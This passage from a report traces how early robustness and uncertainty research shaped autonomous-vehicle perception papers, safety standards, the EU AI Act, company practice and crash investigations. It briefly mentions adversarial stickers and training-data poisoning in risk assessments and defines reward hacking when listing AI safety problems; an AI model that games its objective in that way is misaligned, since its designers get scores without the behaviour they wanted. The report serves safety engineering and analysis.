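The table below lists seven papers from 2019 to 2026 on vehicle perception or safety, which give a better idea of what the totals contain. Two have not appeared earlier in this report. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) is a review of safety techniques by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and Texas A&M University. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) designed a safety layer that stops a car when its neural networks miss an obstacle.

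These seven papers are a small illustrative sample. All of them are about robustness, uncertainty or safety, so they are more likely to cite the early work than driving papers in general. The middle column lists only the early work most relevant to each paper.

| Driving paper | Early work | What the paper does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues, 2019 | Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions | Uses them to test object detectors |
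| Gustafsson and colleagues, 2019 | Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles | Tests both on street scenes |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2020 | Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, temperature scaling, fast gradient sign method | Recommends the first three, mentions the last, tests none |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign attack | Tests an adapted version on a complete simulated car |
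| Yan and Yin, 2025 | Papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow, Carlini and Wagner, Mądry, Cohen | Reviews them as milestones |
| Mao and colleagues, 2026 | Temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, softmax confidence score, deep ensembles | Extends the first, tests the next two, mentions the last |
| Bansal and colleagues, 2026 | Kendall and Gal's two kinds of uncertainty, deep ensembles | Mentions both in one passage |

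A single paper can cite earlier work for different reasons. In a 2026 paper on forecasting whether a small robot car will stay in its lane, Mao and colleagues extended temperature scaling but dismissed deep ensembles in a sentence as too slow for real-time control. They also tested whether several older scores could distinguish normal driving from unfamiliar conditions such as darkness.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score reached an AUROC of 54.2% on that test and Monte Carlo dropout reached 48.5%, both close to chance. The researchers' own score for unusual images reached 83.0%. The researchers adopted temperature scaling, but a citation index would record one reference for it and one for each of the two methods that failed their test.

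Mohseni and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates for detecting a network's errors while a car is driving, but warn that the estimates can take a lot of computation. Another team's version of Monte Carlo dropout for a steering network, for example, needed 128 runs per estimate. Mohseni and colleagues also describe their own error detectors that need less computation, including one that trains a second network to predict when the first will fail. In this case, the engineers took their goal from the early papers but looked for a different way to reach it.

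Their review also shows that authors can misreport the ideas they cite. It links unknown samples to aleatoric uncertainty and cites Kendall and Gal in the same passage, although Kendall and Gal link unfamiliar inputs to epistemic uncertainty. It also calls defensive distillation "an effective defense", more than three years after Carlini and Wagner broke it. Yan and Yin similarly list ImageNet-C's blur, noise and weather effects in a table of attack methods, though no attacker chooses them to fool a particular network.

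Mohseni and colleagues treat deliberate attacks as a security problem, separate from safety, and discuss adversarial examples mainly in their closing remarks on future work. So adversarial examples, the subject with the most papers in CSET's robustness clusters, mattered less to this team than weather, rare objects and misplaced confidence.

Bansal and colleagues cite the early work on uncertainty mainly as an approach they decided against. They object that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but give no firm guarantee of safety. Their own safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm that provably detects any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. In ten simulated runs, the researchers hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the car's neural networks. The car hit the obstacle every time without the safety layer and never with it.

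Bansal and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on single-pixel attacks as evidence that networks are fragile. They do not cite Szegedy or Goodfellow. The early discovery probably still shaped their view of neural networks through later papers, but that influence does not add to the original papers' citation counts.

### Influence without citations

Engineers who use a method from a paper rarely publish anything that cites it. For example, a developer might correct a detector's confidence with scikit-learn's temperature scaling function without ever writing a paper that cites Guo and colleagues. Carmakers and their suppliers also keep much of their testing private. CSET's map contains scholarly publications, so if a company trained every detector on simulated fog after reading Hendrycks and Dietterich, the map would show this only if someone at the company published a paper about it.

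Researchers also tend to credit an idea to its standard reference, which may not be the first paper on it, as the dispute over who discovered adversarial examples illustrates. Citation counts can't show what would have happened without a given paper. Biggio's group was already attacking nonlinear classifiers in 2013, so research on attacks might have grown in much the same way without Szegedy's paper.

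Even a citation from inside the industry is little evidence that a product uses the cited method. The review by Mohseni and colleagues had four authors, three of whom worked at NVIDIA, which supplies computers for cars. Its reference list shows that people at the company knew about Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles by 2020, but not that any car on the road used either method.

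## Have the papers changed safety standards and the vehicles on the road?

Before a car goes on sale, its developers must be able to argue that it is acceptably safe. They often do so in a safety case, a structured argument that backs each claim with evidence. Engineers writing a safety case for a neural network need a list of the ways such networks fail, and several of these lists cite the early papers.

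### From research problems to safety concerns

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five safety problems for AI in general. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) summarises them as avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. Only the last is close to the subject of the early perception papers.

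Borg and colleagues worked with Volvo and other Swedish companies. They planned to sort the research on testing safety-critical machine learning by these five problems, but much of it did not fit, so they made seven categories of their own, including robustness and adversarial attacks.

In a series of workshops, Borg and colleagues asked automotive engineers to consider a camera system that detects animals on the road. The engineers wanted it not to miss animals or brake for ones that weren't there, even in rain, dusk or glare. But by "robustness" they often meant little more than "something you can trust". Borg and colleagues called for research on how to specify an acceptable level of robustness and check that a system reaches it.

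Willers and colleagues published a more precise list for Bosch in 2020, and two of its nine concerns are based directly on the early papers.

| Concern | Early papers cited | Proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable confidence | Guo and colleagues | Calibration or Monte Carlo dropout, tools that show which parts of an image decided the answer, testing |
| Brittleness | Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, Hendrycks and Dietterich | Defences against a stated kind of attacker, reliable confidence scores, tests on corrupted images, close analysis of errors, regular updates |

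Two more concerns are about distribution shift. The others include poor labels, test images that are too similar to the training images, and scores that don't reflect which errors are dangerous. Engineers could have listed these without the early papers.

Willers and colleagues listed defensive distillation among the defences that researchers had soon broken, and found only two that still worked to some degree. One was adversarial training with projected gradient descent. The other was to calculate limits on how far an attack can change the network's outputs, and train the network to keep the worst case acceptable.

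In 2023, Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. They kept brittleness as it was but changed "unreliable confidence information" to "uncertainty quantification challenges", citing Kendall and Gal for the two kinds of uncertainty. They also warned that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty can fail on unfamiliar images, just like its other outputs.

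Abrecht and colleagues deliberately left countermeasures out of the new list because they usually have to be adapted and tested for each system, whereas a concern such as brittleness applies to almost any project that uses a neural network to process camera images. A countermeasure can also address more than one concern. Combining several sensors, for example, helps against both adversarial stickers and detections that flicker from frame to frame.

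Other engineers have used the lists. Safe AI for Automated Driving, a publicly funded German project, organised its safety argument around the concerns. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) cites the 2020 paper and presents an assurance method that takes a similar approach. Abrecht and colleagues state that the idea inspired ISO/PAS 8800, the first specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) devoted to AI safety in road vehicles.

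### What do the standards require?

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a bug in the code. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and a higher level requires stricter development and testing.

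The software safety methods in ISO 26262 suit code that people write line by line. For example, developers may have to show that their tests reach every branch of the code. A single image can run all of a neural network's code, but that doesn't show how the network responds to a pedestrian at dusk, which depends on its weights. The Swedish workshops concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of" deep neural networks. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis by Salay and colleagues, which found that about 40% of the standard's software safety methods did not apply to machine learning.

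A network that misses a pedestrian at dusk may also be working exactly as its developers built it, so ISO 26262 would not count the miss as a malfunction. ISO 21448 fills this gap. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. Abrecht and colleagues use its chain of causes to explain their concerns:

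1. A safety concern, such as brittleness, leaves the network with a weakness.
2. A triggering condition, such as a sticker on a stop sign, exposes the weakness.
3. The network gives a wrong output and misses the sign.
4. The car may then behave dangerously by failing to stop.

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for unsafe situations, including ones they did not foresee, until the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS connect the early papers to this aim, arguing that calibrated confidence and out-of-distribution detection could reduce the number of unknown unsafe situations. However, developers can follow ISO 21448 without these methods.

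UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and does not set a score that a product must reach. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that the standard names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. One clause covers safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and another covers metrics and threshold design. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft has sections on out-of-distribution data, distributional shift, robust learning, and "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification". These are the main subjects of the early papers, except for adversarial attacks, which do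 not appear in any heading.

The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance that developers do not have to follow. ISO also states that the document focuses on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

| Standard | Adversarial attacks | Calibration or uncertainty | Pass mark for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Not covered | Not covered | None |
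| ISO 21448 | Outside its scope, which excludes security threats | Covered only by the general duty to find and reduce weaknesses | None |
| UL 4600 | Named | Uncertainty covered | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No heading names them, but the draft annex covers robust learning | Both named | None |

Attacks get less attention in these documents than in research, partly because carmakers treat them as a security problem. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

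It is hard to establish how much of ISO/PAS 8800 comes from the early papers. They could plausibly have influenced it through the Bosch lists, which cite them and came out before the specification. The draft annex has a heading on "alignment of intention", which resembles a concern that Abrecht and colleagues added in 2023. But Abrecht and colleagues are describing the influence of their own idea, and ISO could have taken much of the same structure from ISO 21448. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers to an annex of that standard as an earlier source of its concepts.

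### Who decides how much error is acceptable?

A developer can measure a network's calibration error or its accuracy under attack, but often cannot calculate what value would make the car safe. Willers and colleagues left this problem open at the end of their 2020 paper, and hoped that standards would eventually supply such thresholds.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Developers have to write an assurance argument for each project instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its AI components. According to that paper, this has not happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but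 can ask the driver to take over.

An invented example shows what the missing step involves. A car approaches the kerb at dusk, and it keeps its speed only if the camera network is at least 95% confident that the road is empty and the radar detects nothing. The concern is that the network may be this confident when a pedestrian is stepping out. Suppose the developer makes three assumptions:

- The company will accept one collision of this kind per 100 million hours of driving.
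- A car meets a pedestrian stepping out at dusk once every 100 hours.
- The radar misses one such pedestrian in 1,000, independently of the camera.

Let p be the share of these pedestrians for whom the network is at least 95% confident in "empty road". If every double miss leads to a collision, the developer needs

(1/100) × p × (1/1,000) ≤ 1/100,000,000

so p can be at most 1 in 1,000. This gives a requirement that engineers can test: at dusk, the network may be that confident in "empty road" for no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. It is stricter than a limit on the expected calibration error (ECE), which a network could meet while missing every pedestrian, as long as pedestrians were rare enough in the test images.

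Temperature scaling could help meet the requirement by lowering the confidence of some wrong answers below 95%. It would also lower the confidence of some correct answers below 95%, so the car would slow down more often on empty roads. The developer therefore needs a second requirement that limits unnecessary slowing.

Next comes the evidence. Suppose the network passes n independent test encounters without a single confident miss. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs

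(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 1/1,000, n is about 3,000. One failure in the test would raise n to about 4,700. Three thousand video frames would not be enough, because at ten frames per second they cover five minutes of driving and may show only a few pedestrians.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about radar. If a hedge hides the pedestrian from both sensors, their failures are no longer independent. Suppose the radar misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The limit on p then falls to 1 in 100,000, and the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

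Even then, the test would support the claim only for conditions like those in the test images. A complete safety case would also need evidence that the test encounters resemble real ones and that the car slows down when confidence drops. The developer would have to keep checking after the car goes on sale. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using weaknesses found during operation as one source of safety requirements, so a near miss could lead to a stricter limit.

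Some engineers would rather not depend on the network's confidence at all. Bansal and colleagues point out that safety certification standards prohibit a car's safety layer from using information from unverifiable machine learning. Their design relaxes this rule only under conditions where they can prove that the safety guarantee still holds. In the example above, the camera's confidence score affects whether the car slows down, so an assessor could reasonably ask for a separate safeguard.

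### Which weaknesses do engineers consider most serious?

In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues tried to rank the weaknesses of perception networks. They took five from an earlier classification: poor generalisation, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that people cannot explain, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They assessed each in two ways for a car with Level 3 automation or above.

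The safety analysis follows ISO 26262 and covers what could go wrong by accident. The security analysis follows ISO/SAE 21434 and covers what an attacker could do, how much harm it would cause and how feasible it would be. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues considered a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rated the impact as high, because the car could crash, and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The combined risk was high.

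Generalisation and robustness were rated high in every security scenario, explainability and plausibility medium, and computing demands low or medium. The proposed responses include adversarial training, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation, so the assessment draws on the early papers for both the problem and possible remedies. Poor calibration is not one of the five weaknesses and comes up only indirectly, for example when a network is highly confident about a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

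The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they acknowledge that they did not use data on real incidents or ask a wider group of experts. Some ratings are debatable. They rated it as easy for an attacker to slip manipulated images into the training data, but this surely depends on how well a company controls its data. They based their rating for the sticker on physical access and did not consider whether a pattern would work on a network the attacker has never seen, even though most published attacks failed when researchers tried them on production cars.

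The assessment does show why the same weakness can belong in both an analysis of accidents and an analysis of attacks. An object unlike anything in the training data might be on the road by chance, or someone might have put it there deliberately. If one team handles only accidents and another handles only attacks, each could assume that the other is responsible for such objects.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover cars?

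Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify how accurate or robust they must be. It also mentions adversarial examples, a term that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013.

The Act's robustness requirement applies to autonomous driving only indirectly, although Pavlitska and colleagues describe autonomous driving as one of the high-risk uses it covers. Cars already need approval under separate EU rules, and Article 2 exempts products under those rules from most of the Act, including the robustness requirement in Article 15. The Act instead amends the vehicle rules so that the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical requirements for AI safety components in cars.

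A carmaker therefore does not violate Article 15 by selling a car with a fragile pedestrian detector. Article 15 could still affect cars if the Commission turns the article's general language into specific tests for vehicle approval. Those tests would have to specify what the standards leave open, such as which attacks a car must resist and how often it may fail.

### What do companies disclose?

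Engineers at suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA have published the lists and reviews described above, which are the best evidence of industrial interest. None of these papers identifies a car on sale that uses Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble or adversarial training.

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, has the closest personal connection to the early papers. Alex Kendall, who wrote the 2017 paper on the two kinds of uncertainty with Yarin Gal, founded the company that year with Amar Shah. In another 2017 paper, McAllister and colleagues, including both founders, argued that every module in a driverless car should pass on its uncertainty. This research probably influenced Wayve's early work. But the company has since concentrated on training a single system to drive from sensor data, which is quite different from the chain of separate modules in that paper. The founders'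 earlier research is therefore weak evidence of how Wayve's software handles uncertainty today.

Waymo's paper *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) looks for the most useful objects to add to a detector's training data. It distinguishes rare objects from merely difficult ones. More examples help with a rare vehicle shape, but they do little for an object that is ambiguous because only a few laser points hit it. This is much the same as the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

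The Waymo team found the rare objects by training a second model, rather than by using dropout or an ensemble. The model estimated how common each object's internal description was in the training data, and the team selected the uncommon ones. The method improved detection of rare objects by about 31%. This use of uncertainty needs no extra computation in the car, because engineers select the objects while preparing the training data. The paper describes research, though, and does not show which methods Waymo used to train the software in its taxis.

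Some of the evidence about Tesla comes from NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving. The system has software that detects unusable camera images, which is one of the functions that research on unfamiliar images was supposed to make possible. NHTSA's public summary does not describe how this software works, so there is no basis for linking it to a particular paper.

Mobileye, which supplies camera systems to many carmakers, has described a different approach to perception errors that it calls True Redundancy. One subsystem builds a model of the surroundings from cameras alone, and another builds one from radar and lidar. If each made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. The approach doesn't require a network to detect its own errors, but it assumes that the two subsystems fail for different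 reasons, an assumption that was also important in the example of the pedestrian at dusk.

Companies probably use more of the early research than they disclose. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation, and testing a detector on blurred or noisy images is an obvious precaution. Companies are less likely to run deep ensembles in a moving car, because they multiply the computation. Patents would not show which methods are in use, since companies patent many ideas that they never put into a product.

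### What caused the crashes behind the research?

In 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system died in a crash near Williston, Florida. Kendall and Gal cited the crash as a case for better uncertainty estimates and, like Tesla, pointed to the difficulty of seeing a lorry's white trailer against a bright sky.

In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB put much less emphasis on the colour of the trailer. The lorry had turned left across the car's path. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing vehicles, and the system neither warned the driver nor braked. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

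A better uncertainty estimate would have helped only if another part of the system had been designed to respond to it. The car could have slowed down, but only if Tesla had decided that it should do so for uncertain objects across the road. A warning might have been less useful, because the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

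The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, in which the software kept relabelling the woman crossing the road, is a better example of the problem that concerned the researchers. If the software had carried several possible labels forward, as McAllister and colleagues recommended, it might have predicted her path in time.

Even the right label might not have been enough, because the NTSB found that Uber had not designed its system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's ordinary Volvo emergency braking system while its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three. In this case, a conventional safety system might have helped more than a better uncertainty estimate.

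### Can Waymo's safety record show whether the methods work?

Waymo has found that its driverless taxis have far fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do. This result reflects the whole service, including the taxis' lidar, radar and cameras, their detailed maps, and Waymo's decisions about where they may drive. Any of these could explain part of the difference, as could the fact that computers don't drive drunk or get distracted by phones.

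To measure the effect of one method, Waymo would have to compare two versions of its software that differ only in that method. On public roads, this would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose the taxis have one injury crash per million miles, and better uncertainty estimates would prevent 5% of these crashes. If each version drives M million miles, the expected difference is 0.05M crashes, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(1.95M). Each version would have to drive about three billion miles for the expected difference to be twice the typical chance difference.

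Engineers could answer the question much faster in a simulator, by replaying the same difficult scenes with and without the method and counting how often the car brakes too late or for no reason. The result would depend on whether the simulator reproduces the unfamiliar conditions in which uncertainty estimates are supposed to help.

Recalls are also hard to interpret. In February 2024, Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo found that its cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The situation resembles the unfamiliar inputs studied in the early research, but the error was in prediction, and the cars may have detected the pickup correctly.

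Waymo issued another recall that June, after a driverless car hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. The software had assigned poles too low a damage value, so it did not treat hitting one as serious enough to avoid. A perfectly calibrated detector would not have prevented that crash. But recalls cover only the failures that safeguards did not catch, so they don't show that calibration or uncertainty estimates are useless.
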